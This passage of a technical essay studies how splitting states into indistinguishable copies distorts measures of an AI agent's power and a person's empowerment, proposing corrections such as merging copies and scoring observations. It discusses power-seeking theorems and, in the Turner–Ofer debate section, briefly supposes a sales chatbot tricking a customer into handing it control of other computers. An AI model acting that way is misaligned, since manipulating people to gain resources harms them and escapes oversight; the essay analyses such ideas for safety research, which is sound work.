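        total = total + (V(s) - R(s)) * (1 - discount) / discount
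    return total / n
```

Turner bounds the error of this estimate using Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded quantities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that an estimate from n draws is off by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). This probability is at most δ if n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

The difference between 0.667 for the base model and 0.646 for the chance split with k = 2 is 1/48. To separate them, each estimate should be within half that difference of its true value, so ε = 1/96. With δ = 0.05, this requires about 17,000 draws per model. Separating the base model's 2/3 from the agent-chosen split's 3/4 takes only about 1,060 draws per model, because the gap is four times as wide. For the redraw split at γ = 0.4, where the score is 0.668, the same calculation gives more than four million draws per model.

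Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance between draws, but the variances for these two models are known to be 1/18 for the base model and 95/2,304 for the chance split. Given these variances, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference 95% of the time with about 2,900 draws per model.

Using the same draws for both models is far more efficient. For each draw of R(A), R(B1) and R(B2), compute

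before = (max(R(A), R(B1)) + max(R(A), R(B2)))/2,
after = max(R(A), (R(B1) + R(B2))/2).

The first line gives B the reward of each copy in turn, so its average is still 2/3, and the average of the second line is 31/48. Most of the variation between draws is common to both lines and cancels in the difference, which has a standard deviation of 0.041. By the same standard as before, about 50 draws are enough. By the convexity argument, the difference is never negative, so a single draw with a positive difference, which happens one time in three, shows that the split has lowered POWER.

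## Deciding whether a changed score is a real gain in control

When a score goes up after someone redraws a model, the agent may be able to do more, or the model may just have more states in it. A gain in control is real only if the agent can now achieve some goal, defined on distinguishable outcomes, that it couldn't achieve before or couldn't achieve as reliably.

A goal of this kind gives a reward g to each observation, so states that look the same get the same reward. "Keep the red lamp on" is such a goal, but "end up in B2 rather than B1" is not if B1 and B2 are copies. A goal's optimal value will measure how attainable it is.

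### Why splitting a state makes no such goal easier

For any goal g, the optimal values in the base model satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its own reward plus the discounted value of the best next step:

V(s) = g(observation(s)) + γ × max over actions c of Σₜ P(t | s, c) V(t).

For γ below 1, only one set of values satisfies this equation. If two sets did, and d were the largest difference between them at any state, their right-hand sides would differ by at most γd. The left-hand sides would therefore also differ by at most γd, so d ≤ γd, which is only possible if d = 0.

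It is therefore enough to guess the optimal values for the split model and check that they satisfy the split model's equation. The guess W is that nothing changes, so every old state keeps its value and every copy is worth what B was worth:

W(s) = V(s) for every state s other than B, and W(Bi) = V(B) for every copy Bi.

A state outside the class has the same reward as before. An action that used to lead to B now leads to the copies with the same total probability, and every copy is worth V(B), so the action's value is unchanged. In an agent-chosen split, one action becomes k actions, each with the same value as the original, so the maximum is also unchanged.

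Each copy Bi has the same observation as B, and so the same reward. Its probability of moving to each state outside the copies is also the same, and its total probability of staying among the copies equals B's probability of staying at B. The equation at Bi is therefore the old equation at B. This means W satisfies the split model's equation at every state, and since only one set of values can do that, W gives the optimal values. The split therefore doesn't change how attainable any goal is from any state. This holds for the agent-chosen, chance and redraw splits, with any number of copies.

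The first step of the proof assumes that copies share a reward. If rewards are instead drawn separately for each state, Bi's reward need not equal B's, so that step fails.

Goals that aren't sums of rewards, such as "see the red lamp before the green one", need a different argument. An agent in the base model can imitate any policy from the split model by keeping a private record of which copy it would be in and updating that record at random with the split model's probabilities. An observer would see the same sequences with the same probabilities. In the other direction, an agent in the split model can imitate any policy from the base model by ignoring the copy labels. The two models therefore allow the same distributions over what observers see, and any goal that depends only on those distributions is equally attainable in both.

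### A room where nothing can change

Raw scores can rank two states in the wrong order. From state X, the agent can settle in C, where a red lamp stays on forever, or in D, where a green lamp does. State Y is one of ten copies that make up a room where a green lamp stays on forever. The agent can move from any copy to any other in one step, or stay where it is, but it can't leave the room or affect the lamp.

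| Measure | X | Y, copies counted separately | Y, room as one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state count | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Empowerment, one step | 1 bit | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, uniform per-state draw | 2/3 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

The count includes the current state. Without it, X would have 2, because the agent can't stay in X, while Y would still have 10, because the agent can stay in its current copy. POWER leaves out the reward for being in Y now but counts that copy's reward from the next step on, so the agent has ten rewards to choose from.

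All three measures rank Y above X, although X is at least as good for every goal and better for every goal that prefers red light. Suppose a goal gives reward r to red light and w to green. Leaving out the current state, an agent in X can get max(r, w) at every step, while an agent in Y gets w. An assistant programmed to increase a person's raw empowerment would lead that person out of X and into the room, where red light is unavailable.

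The example would work with fewer than ten copies. With two, X and Y tie on empowerment and POWER. Y leads on both with three copies and on the count with four.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER reaches its upper limit, the expected maximum reward over all states, if the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. The room, treated as its own model, meets these conditions. It therefore has the highest POWER possible for a ten-state model under this reward distribution, even though nothing visible in it can change.

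The verdict would be less clear if the room's lamp were blue. Someone who wants blue light does better in Y than in X, so one goal becomes more attainable, but only by luck, because the agent still has no control over what happens. This is why the rule is worded with "only if".

A stricter version requires that at least one goal becomes more attainable and none becomes less so. The blue room fails because there will always be some goal for which red or green light is better than blue. X also fails when compared with the blue room, so the strict version can't rank the two. It can still show that ten copies of the blue room are no better than one, because every goal is equally attainable either way.

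### Who decides how many states there are

In a 2021 online debate with Turner about duplicated states, a commenter called Ofer objected that POWER depends on arbitrary choices in how someone draws the model, unless they choose the reward distribution well. In Ofer's example, a student keeps a blog, which no one reads, about every action they take. If the state includes the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and POWER is equal everywhere.

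Suppose one action leads to a dead end A, and another leads to a state H from which the agent can settle in C or D. POWER is 1/2 at A and 2/3 at H. If the state also includes a log of the agent's first two actions, the second action at A changes only the log, but it now selects between two permanent states with separate rewards. POWER at A therefore rises to 2/3, the same as at H, although no goal about anything outside the log has become easier to attain from A.

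Turner once accepted a version of the objection, in which a dead end might be a million states that only seem similar to us, but rejects it in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (an MDP is a Markov decision process). Engineers who build an agent decide what it takes in and what actions it can send out. If the next input depends only on the current input and the latest action, these encodings and the workings of the environment fully determine the model. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" is really "5 googolplex" states is therefore about the agent's encoding, and Turner calls it "both falsifiable and false". Turner accepts that if it were true, and reward functions could tell all those states apart, optimal agents would tend to die at once because they would have so many endings to choose from.

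The number of states is a matter of fact once the encoding is given. There is one "game over" state if the agent's input is the game screen, but four if its input is the program's whole memory, including the unread variable for the player's last direction. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code. But having four states in the encoding doesn't show that the player has four endings that anyone else would call different.

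A commenter named Adam agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with the reasons, arguing that the subjective step is the choice of interface. As an example, Adam redrew Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Surviving then leads to a dead end just as dying does, so surviving no longer counts as seeking more POWER. Adam thought that modellers have to balance simplicity, which counts against Ofer's blog, with good performance, which counts against the three-state game. Adam expected many acceptable models to lie between these extremes and to lead mostly to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

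The decision rule excludes both extremes without any such balancing. It excludes Ofer's log because the log separates states that look the same, and Adam's three-state game because the game merges states that look different. For example, the game merges a screen where the player has eaten a cherry with one where they have eaten an apple, which removes goals the player could have pursued. Adam's point still applies to the observation map, because someone has to decide whose observations go into it. After that, whether two states look different to those observers is an empirical question.

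Turner replied to Adam that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict what agents will do, one considers the encodings people might give them, chooses a reward distribution for each, and works out what the theory implies. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim that it does. The ten-copy room shows how large the difference can be when an encoding contains copies.

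Adam also worried that checking the "5 googolplex" claim would require running optimal agents, which could be dangerous if they sought power. Turner answered that the environment's dynamics and the agent's encodings are enough to check it. That seems right, and the decision rule can also be applied without running agents, because partition refinement needs only the model and the observation map.

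Ofer's next example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written, including anything the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. POWER is again the same everywhere. Turner agreed and saw no problem, because in a model made only of text, most goals don't favour any particular kind of message. Ofer had in mind the world around the chatbot, where the right message might trick the customer into giving the chatbot control of other computers. Turner objected that this was a different model, which includes resources outside the text. In either model, two messages sent to a closed window lead to duplicate states if nobody will ever read them and they have no other effect, but not if the company reads its logs.

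Ofer later generalised the blog into an "action logger" that anyone could add to any environment, and that records what the agent does without affecting anything else. Ofer argued that it would be strange if adding one removed agents' tendency to seek power. Turner answered that this depends on the goals. If the goals carry over from the original model, their rewards don't depend on the log and agents behave as before. The tendency disappears only if every logged state gets its own new reward, because goals can then reward any sequence of actions.

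So Turner and Ofer largely agree on the mathematics, and much of the remaining dispute comes from considering different observers. Turner wants to predict what an agent will do, and an agent can respond to any difference in its input, so for him the observer that matters is the agent. Ofer wants POWER to match what people ordinarily mean by power, and a blog that no one reads gives the student no power over anyone else. Adam is thinking of the designer, who decides what the agent will observe.

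An agent that reads the program's memory can tell the four "game over" states apart, so they aren't strictly copies for that agent. It has gained control over one variable in its input, and Turner is right to expect an agent with a goal about that variable to use that control. Someone watching the screen can still distinguish only two outcomes, the player dying or staying alive.

### Labels, memories and future instruments

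Now suppose B is split into two copies, the agent chooses which copy it enters, and a neighbour can read the copy's label but the agent can't. If the neighbour wants the label to be 2, the agent can make it 2 by taking action b2. With a separate reward for each outcome that somebody can distinguish, POWER at s0 rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and this time the gain in control is real. The label still doesn't count towards the agent's own empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it. Both scores can be right, for different observers, so anyone who reports a score should say whose observations it covers.

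In the redraw split, the agent's control also depends on whether the neighbour tells it the label. If the neighbour does, the agent can stop when it hears "2", and a single redraw raises its chance of ending with that label from 1/2 to 3/4. Otherwise redrawing doesn't help, because the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2 however often the agent draws.

The agent's memory is harder to classify. Suppose the agent can enter the green room by the left door or the right, and remembers which one it used. The two memories are different states, and the agent can tell them apart. But if memories count as outcomes, an agent with a memory has control everywhere. Alone in a bare cell, it can think "left" or "right" at each step, and after ten steps it has chosen one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memories. That is 10 bits of control, compared with 1 bit for the choice of lamps in state X. Ofer's blog example raises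 the same problem, with a blog in place of the agent's memory.

The agent does control its memories, so the gain is real if goals may be about memories. A measure of control over the outside world should leave memory out of the observation map but still let the agent use it to choose actions. This measure still counts any effect that memory has on the outside world. For example, if the agent later tells someone which door it used, that remark is an observation.

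Suppose no test available today can tell two vials apart, but in 100 steps a new instrument will show which isotope each contains. If the model includes that instrument, partition refinement will separate the vials, so they aren't copies.

The size of the gain depends on the discount rate γ. Suppose a goal gives reward 1 at every step from the 100th onwards if the instrument shows the second isotope, and 0 otherwise. If its value is multiplied by 1 − γ, so that the maximum is 1, an agent that can choose its vial gets γ¹⁰⁰, and an agent that receives one at random gets half as much on average. The advantage of choosing is about 0.18 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.00001 at γ = 0.9. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone will ever build the instrument, these advantages are a tenth as large.

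Even these figures hold only if the agent knows which vial is which. If nothing available today distinguishes them, including any record of where they came from, the agent does no better than chance.

It seems reasonable to count only instruments that somebody might use in the period the score covers. If every imaginable instrument counted, hardly any two physical objects would be copies.

### Outcomes that look different but matter to nobody

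Under the rule, control that is visible but pointless still counts as a real gain. For example, the board of useless switches described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues scores 9 bits, while help with the person's four goals scores 3.70. The 9 bits count because "leave the third switch up" is a goal about something visible, and the person can attain it only if the switches respond. The ten-copy room offers no goal of this kind. The board would be like that room only if the switches were covered so that nobody could ever see or feel their positions. Empowerment would then still be 9 bits on raw states, but 0 on observations.

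Over T steps, a board of m switches scores T × log₂(m + 1) bits, and help with N goals scores log₂(NT + 1). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the board scores higher than the help for any T if the switches outnumber the goals. With three steps and four goals, even two switches are enough, because they allow 3³ = 27 distinguishable paths, compared with 13 for the help.

One way to exclude the switches is to count only goals that the person might have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this with Heitzig and Potham's probabilities of attaining each goal on a list. The probabilities are 0 for all four goals when only the board responds, and 1 for all four when the robot helps. However, somebody has to write the list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different list gives different numbers. Judging duplicated states doesn't require a list, because a split that makes no visible goal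 easier can't help with any visible goal on any list.

Another of their examples shows that "attainable" can also be ambiguous. A person has two possible goals, and the interface delivers the chosen one nine times in ten. In a second version, someone has swapped the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. In both versions, an observer who knows how the interface works learns 0.9 bits from the outcome about which goal the person was pursuing. But in the second, a person who carries on as before never gets what they want.

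Under the decision rule as stated, the swap causes no loss of control, because an optimal agent would know about it and use the opposite control. That is correct for an ideal agent but not for a person who doesn't know about the swap. When a score is about people, how attainable a goal is should depend on how they actually behave. The proof about splitting then also requires that the duplicated actions don't change how often the person heads for B, because someone who managed well with one button but is confused by two identical ones has lost some control.

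### An ordering that needs no reward distribution

The stricter version of the rule, in which some goals gain and none loses, resembles an ordering in Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how people lose power by relying on an AI system that can only give advice. Oberman regards the reward distribution as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems and avoids using one. For each policy, Oberman records the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. One state is at least as powerful as another if every such record available from the second is also available from the first. Equivalently, the first state's optimal value is at least as high as the second's for every utility function.

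"Every utility function" includes functions that reward B1 and not B2, so copies can cause errors here too. Suppose the agent can settle in any of the copies B1 to Bk from state q, but only in B1 from another state, q₁. From either state, the agent ends up in a state that looks like B and stays there forever. As γ approaches 1, the time spent in the starting state stops mattering, so the only possible record from q₁ is "always in B1". From q, the agent can also have the record "always in B2", or the same for any other copy. The ordering therefore puts q strictly above q₁, although every visible outcome the agent can bring about from q is also possible from q₁.

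The limit matters because Oberman counts the starting state and keeps γ below 1. If a utility rewards only being in q₁, an agent that starts there always scores higher than one that starts elsewhere, which arrives at least one step later, if at all. The same argument works for any two states, so with discounting, the ordering never ranks two different states of one model. Leaving out the starting state, as POWER does, would put q above q₁ at every discount rate.

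Oberman's results avoid this difficulty because they compare the same state at different levels of influence. At level ε, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts on their own plan. Their power is the value they can guarantee for each utility, whatever the adviser says. But copies can still produce a false loss of power. Suppose a person in q has a utility of 1 for being in B1 and 0 for everything else. An adviser who always recommends B2 multiplies the guaranteed value by 1 − ε. At ε = 0.3, the person seems to have lost 30% of their ability to get what they want, even though nobody can see any difference in what happens.

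Both errors disappear if the utilities must be constant on each class. In the limit, q and q₁ then tie, and the person in q loses nothing however much they follow the advice. Oberman's general result is that more influence never increases what a person can guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. This still holds under the restriction because it holds for every utility.

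Actions need the same treatment, because Oberman's utilities can depend on them. If two buttons in a dead end do nothing, "always press the first" and "always press the second" are still different records, so the dead end seems to offer a choice. This is correct if the score is meant to cover which button the person presses. Otherwise, the utilities must also give both buttons the same value.

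## Correcting a measure that fails the test

There are at least four ways to stop copies from changing a score. One can merge each class into a single state before computing anything, or keep the model unchanged and score observations instead of raw states. For POWER, one can draw a single reward for each class. For measures that use a list of goals, one can require every goal to apply equally to all the copies in a class.

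| Correction | What it requires | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Merge copies first | All transition probabilities, for partition refinement | Anything that refers to raw labels, such as a task reward for reaching B2 |
| Score observations | The observation map | Scores over horizons too short for a difference to show |
| One reward per class | The classes, and a free choice of reward distribution | Theorems that permute rewards among raw states |
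| Goals on classes | The classes, and a list of goals | Comparisons between people who write different lists |

Merging is the most general correction, because it works with any formula and also shrinks the model. After a split into a thousand copies, it reduces 1,002 states to 3. Merging an agent-chosen split leaves k actions that all lead to B. These duplicate actions affect the scores of some measures, though not the three main ones, so it is safer to merge the actions too.

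Drawing one reward per class leaves the model unchanged, but the theorems about most permutations must then be restated for permutations of rewards among classes instead of raw states.

### Where the corrections agree and where they differ

If B1 to Bk are exact copies and no other states look alike, all four corrections give the base model's scores. Merging turns the split model back into the base model, apart from the duplicate actions. Scoring observations works because each way of acting produces the same observations with the same probabilities as before the split. The other two corrections work because a split doesn't change the value of a goal that doesn't distinguish between copies.

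The corrections can disagree when two states look alike now but not later. Suppose the agent can choose between B1 and B2 in the earlier model, where B1 leads through W1 to a red lamp and B2 leads through W2 to a green one. Partition refinement keeps B1 and B2 separate, so there is nothing to merge, even though an observer sees no difference between them for the first two steps.

| Measure at s0 | After merging | On observations |
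|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state count | 8 | 6 |
| Empowerment, one step | 1.585 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, three steps | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
| POWER, γ approaching 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| POWER, γ approaching 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

One-step empowerment on observations misses some of the agent's control here, because its first action determines the lamp's colour. Measuring empowerment over three steps fixes this.

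The merged model gives the less accurate POWER score. It has separate rewards for B1 and B2, so a very impatient agent seems to have three outcomes to choose from, even though B1 and B2 are indistinguishable when the reward arrives. Attaching rewards to observations rather than classes removes the extra outcome, so it is better for POWER, though the choice makes no difference with exact copies.

### What a coarse observation map erases

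All four corrections depend on the observation map, so any mistake in the map carries over to them. From state X, the agent can settle with a red lamp or a green one. If the only observer is a camera that records both colours as the same grey, the two outcomes count as copies. Empowerment at X then falls from 1 bit to 0, and POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Those scores are correct for the camera but too low for a person in the room who can tell red from green.

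The data-processing inequality, which Dai and colleagues used for their goal signatures, implies that a coarser map can never raise empowerment. So a low score on observations could mean that the agent has little control or that the camera is poor, but a high score can't come from the map being too coarse.

POWER has no such guarantee. Suppose action a leads to a dark room and action b leads to a red or a green lamp at random. For an observer who sees colour, b is a gamble between two outcomes, and POWER is 31/48. The camera merges the two lamps, so b leads to a single certain outcome and POWER rises to 2/3.

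Learned maps can also erase control. Bastankhah and colleagues study two representations that an agent learns when it maximises empowerment. The "forward" representation groups states by what the agent can do next, so it ignores the colour of a maze's walls. The "backward" representation, from the earlier example, treats a locked door and an open one as the same. Neither is a safe substitute for an observation map, because the forward representation omits the visible wall colour and the backward one omits whether the door is locked. Earlier methods gave both representations the same form, but Bastankhah and colleagues found that enforcing this symmetry reduces the mutual information between the agent's skills and their outcomes.

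### Testing a measure based on goals

The measure that Heitzig and Potham built from a sum like summed reachability uses neither channels nor random rewards:

I = log₂ Σ (probability of attaining goal g)^ζ, summed over all goals g.

With two copies, ζ = 2 and no discounting, it gives these scores at s0, in bits:

| Goals | Base model | Agent-chosen split | Chance split | Redraw split, two steps |
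|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each final state | 1 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 1.087 |
| Each class of final states | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The redraw figure comes from an agent that can end in the copy it wants with probability 3/4, so the sum is 1 + 2 × (3/4)² = 2.125.

The score falls in the chance split because of the exponent ζ. With k copies the score is log₂(1 + k^(1−ζ)), which is 1 bit for every k if ζ = 1. But Heitzig and Potham prove that their preference for reliable outcomes requires ζ > 1, so uncertainty about an invisible label lowers the score as if it were unreliability. Setting ζ = 1 would not fix the measure, because the agent-chosen split gives log₂(k + 1) for any ζ, which grows with k.

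Their other axioms explain the rise in the agent-chosen split. Under these axioms, adding an unattainable goal doesn't change the score, the score rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable, and it depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Adding "be in B2" to a list that already contains "be in B1" therefore leaves the score the same while B2 is out of reach, but the score must rise once the agent can reach B2. The axioms can't express that the two goals are the same, so whoever writes the list has to avoid including the same goal twice.

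#### What the papers say about refining the model

Heitzig and Potham were aware of the problem. In a footnote to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the measure, they consider making each final state a goal. They reject the idea, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements", and splitting a state into copies is one such refinement. They suggest using a partition instead, so that every possible course of events fulfils exactly one goal. The classes of final states form such a partition, but so do the raw final states, so the suggestion doesn't by itself determine which to use.

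In deriving the attainment probability in the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham say that they could have added axioms about refining the model, but that these would have needed complicated notation, so they chose the simplest formula that worked. The attainment probability passes the test even without those axioms, because a split doesn't change an optimal agent's chance of entering the class, and the measure fails because of its list of goals.

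An appendix to the 2026 paper then proposes the kind of list that the 2025 footnote warned against. It observes that a separate list of goals invites distortion and manipulation, for instance because some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, it makes every state a goal, including states along the way. The score then follows from a recursion over next states s′:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ (probability of reaching s′ when aiming for it)^ζ × 2^I(s′).

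In the base model, as γ approaches 1, the right-hand side at s0 is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After an agent-chosen split, it is k + 2. These are the reachable-state counts, so the alternative fails in the same way as the count. For the chance split with k = 2 and ζ = 2, the right-hand side is 2.5, which gives 1.32 bits instead of the base model's 1.58. The alternative doesn't require a list of goals, but whoever defines the states still decides how many variations each goal has. Summing over classes of next states would keep the recursion and remove the error.

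Another appendix gives a symmetry argument for ζ = 2. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, the score is log₂ k. If the outcome is random whatever the person does, the score with ζ = 2 is −log₂ k, which is interpreted there as nature having all the power. If every action leads to B, the score is 0. If B is then split into a thousand copies, one of which is reached by chance, and each copy counts as a goal, the score falls to −9.97 bits. Under the appendix's interpretation, nature has gained power over the person, even though the split only adds a random label that nobody can see.

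#### Consequences for an assistant

For their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase a person's power in a small grid world, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way.

Copies could weaken this incentive. Suppose there are five cells on each side of the door and the person can reliably reach any accessible cell. Ignoring discounting, opening the door doubles the number of attainable goals, a gain of 1 bit. If a modeller splits each cell on the person's side into ten copies that the person can choose between, the gain falls to log₂(55/50), or about 0.14 bits. The robot then has much less reason to open the door, even though the door matters just as much to the person.

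Defining goals on classes may not be enough if the measure also models human error. Heitzig and Potham often assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how well the action serves the goal and β is how rational the person is. Let Q be 1 for an action that attains the goal and 0 otherwise, and let e^β = 9. With two actions, the person attains either goal with probability 0.9, and the score is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits.

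After an agent-chosen split with k = 2, two of the three actions lead to B. A person who wants B succeeds with probability 18/19, and a person who wants A succeeds with probability 9/11. The score falls to 0.65 bits, although the goals are "A" and "any copy of B". With a thousand copies, the score is very close to 0, because a person who wants A will nearly always choose one of the thousand actions that lead to B.

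Some loss is plausible if the person really faces a thousand buttons. But if the extra actions exist only in the model, the loss is spurious, and the modeller needs to merge the duplicate actions as well as the states.

### Copies that differ slightly

A more basic limitation is that merging only works on exact copies. Suppose B1 and B2 each show a lamp, and the lamps differ in brightness by one part in a million. If any observer in the model can register the difference, partition refinement separates the two states. In the agent-chosen split, the count at s0 then goes back up from 3 to 4, empowerment from 1 bit to 1.585, and POWER from 2/3 to 3/4. A larger difference, such as one red lamp and one green, would give the same scores.

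Strictly speaking, this is a gain in control, because someone could have a goal about the brightness. But it seems wrong for a barely visible difference to count as much as an obvious one, and a thousand slightly different lamps would give the agent almost 10 bits.

A realistic sensor already solves part of the problem for empowerment. Suppose the agent chooses the lamp, but the observer mistakes it for the other one with probability e. The channel from action to reading is the same as in the earlier case of partial control over the copy, so the capacity again falls smoothly to 1 bit as e approaches 0.5, where the observer is only guessing which lamp it is.

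However, the lamp stays on, so the observer can take more readings. If the errors are independent and e = 0.4, a majority vote over 101 readings is wrong about 2% of the time, which raises the score from 1.015 bits to at least 1.49 bits. With exact copies, the score stays at 1 bit no matter how many readings the observer takes. The amount a near-copy adds to the score therefore depends on how long the observer can look.

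#### Correlated rewards

For POWER, a graded correction is to give similar states correlated rewards. Let the rewards X and Y of two near-copies be normal, with the same mean, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The larger of the two is

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The difference X − Y has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So, on average, the larger reward exceeds the mean by

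σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

This is 0.564σ for independent rewards, 0.178σ at ρ = 0.9 and 0 when the rewards are identical.

At s0 the agent can also choose A, whose reward is independent of the two copies' rewards. The gap between the largest and smallest of three numbers is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, and by symmetry the largest reward exceeds the mean reward by half of that gap on average. If the agent chooses between the copies, POWER at s0 therefore exceeds the mean reward by σ(2 + √(1 − ρ))/(2√π). If chance chooses between them, the agent compares A with the average of the two copies, and POWER at s0 exceeds the mean reward by (σ/2)√((3 + ρ)/π).

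| Correlation ρ | Choice between the two copies only | s0, agent-chosen split | s0, chance split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564σ | 0.846σ | 0.489σ |
| 0.5 | 0.399σ | 0.764σ | 0.528σ |
| 0.9 | 0.178σ | 0.653σ | 0.557σ |
| 0.99 | 0.056σ | 0.592σ | 0.563σ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.564σ | 0.564σ |

Both errors disappear as ρ approaches 1, but the agent-chosen one shrinks slowly because of the square root. Even at a correlation of 0.99, a choice between the copies is worth a tenth as much as with independent rewards. With many near-copies, the remaining error can add up, so a modeller who picks a correlation that seems high may still get an inflated score.

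### The same problem in research on freedom of choice

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure freedom by the set of options a person can choose from. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three plausible axioms and showed that the only way to satisfy all three is to count the options, a rule they called a "naive principle".

The first axiom is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since none of them leaves any choice. The second is that two different options offer more freedom than one. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

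Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, each axiom looks harmless until two options are really the same. Suppose B1 and B2 are copies. Under the first axiom, {A} and {B1} offer equal freedom. Under the third, they remain equal when B2 is added to both, so a choice between two copies, {B1, B2}, counts as much as a choice between two different outcomes, {A, B2}. The second axiom fails on its own, because it ranks {B1, B2} above {B1}.

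*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes a case where the options differ slightly. One person has ten ways of walking to work, and another has one way of walking and one of cycling. Counting options ranks the first person as freer, although the second arguably has more freedom.

Fayard and colleagues also hold that duplicating an option adds no freedom. They describe each option by how well it does on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment or mobility, and ignore any option that is worse than another. This removes copies, but also options that aren't copies. If a red lamp and a green one are equally good on every dimension, they count as one option, and if the red one is slightly worse, it doesn't count. That may be reasonable for measuring welfare, but a measure of control should include the ability to choose the worse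 lamp.

#### Grouping similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, keep the counting but add information about which options are similar. Their rule divides the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar to one another, and counts the groups. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice: A Technical Comment*, shows that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. One is the earlier axiom of indifference between sets that offer no choice, and the other two are conditions on adding and combining options that take similarity into account.

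If "similar" means "is a copy of", the groups are the classes, and the rule gives the same answer as merging. The rule also handles near-copies, since one can call two lamps similar if their brightness differs by less than some threshold. But a lamp can then be similar to two others that are not similar to each other. Suppose ten lamps get gradually brighter, and each is similar only to its immediate neighbours. The fewest possible groups is five, each containing two neighbouring lamps. Merging every similar pair in turn would put all ten lamps into one group, although the first and last look quite different.

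The rule still treats each pair of options as either the same or different, with nothing in between. A slightly wider threshold can halve the score. Any two options further apart than the threshold count as equally different, so a red lamp can count as no more different from a working telephone than from a green lamp.

### Weighting outcomes by similarity

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because a forest with ten kinds of beetle is less varied than one with ten unrelated animals. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, take as input the share pᵢ of each species and the similarity zᵢⱼ of each pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. One member of their family of measures is

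effective number = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

The double sum is the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. For shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 with no similarity between species, the sum is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, so there are 2.67 effective species. If the last two species are identical, their two cross terms add 1/8, which raises the sum to 1/2 and lowers the effective number to 2.

These are also the shares of outcomes when an agent at s0 goes to A half the time and divides the rest equally between two copies. But a chance split produces the same shares, so the effective number can't tell control from luck. Empowerment can, because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. One way to combine the two ideas is to replace both entropies in the formula for empowerment with a version that includes similarity:

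H_Z = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ).

If the two copies have similarity z to each other and 0 to A, the maximum in the agent-chosen split is log₂(1 + 2/(1 + z)). In the chance split, the terms that contain z cancel, so the score is 1 bit for any z.

| Similarity z | Effective number for shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Empowerment, agent-chosen split | Empowerment, chance split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 1.585 bits | 1 bit |
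| 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.222 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 1.037 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This version passes the test on exact copies and changes smoothly for near-copies, but it loses some properties of mutual information, and it can be negative. Suppose y is fully similar to both x and w, which are completely different from each other. One action leads to y, and another leads to x or w with equal probability. If the agent picks each action half the time, the adjusted entropy is 0.21 bits overall but averages 0.5 bits once the action is known, so the adjusted mutual information is −0.29 bits. The maximum over action probabilities can't be negative, because an agent that always takes the same action scores 0, but the usual guarantee that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this maximum no longer applies.

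### Who supplies the similarities

Whoever fills in a similarity table has a lot of influence over the score. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, looked for a ranking of option sets that reflects diversity without relying on preferences. He found that how distances are measured is crucial, and that each proposal he examined leads to an impossibility result, meaning that no ranking satisfies all of that proposal's conditions.

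Similarities can instead come from preferences. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, treat two outcomes as equivalent for a person if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference the model allows. They call a person's influence over outcomes relevant to that person "freedom", and influence over outcomes relevant to others "power over others". In the earlier example of a label that only a neighbour can read, if the agent can't care about the label but the neighbour can, the agent has a choice of two outcomes when we measure its own freedom and three when we measure its power over the neighbour.

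But someone still has to decide which preferences to allow. A per-state draw allows a preference for B1 over B2, so the two copies are not equivalent and nothing merges. We can exclude that preference only if we have already decided that B1 and B2 are the same.

Sensor error rates are less open to dispute because anyone can measure them, but they only show whether an observer can tell two outcomes apart, not how much the difference matters. Two easily distinguished shades of green have an error rate near zero, just as red and green do.

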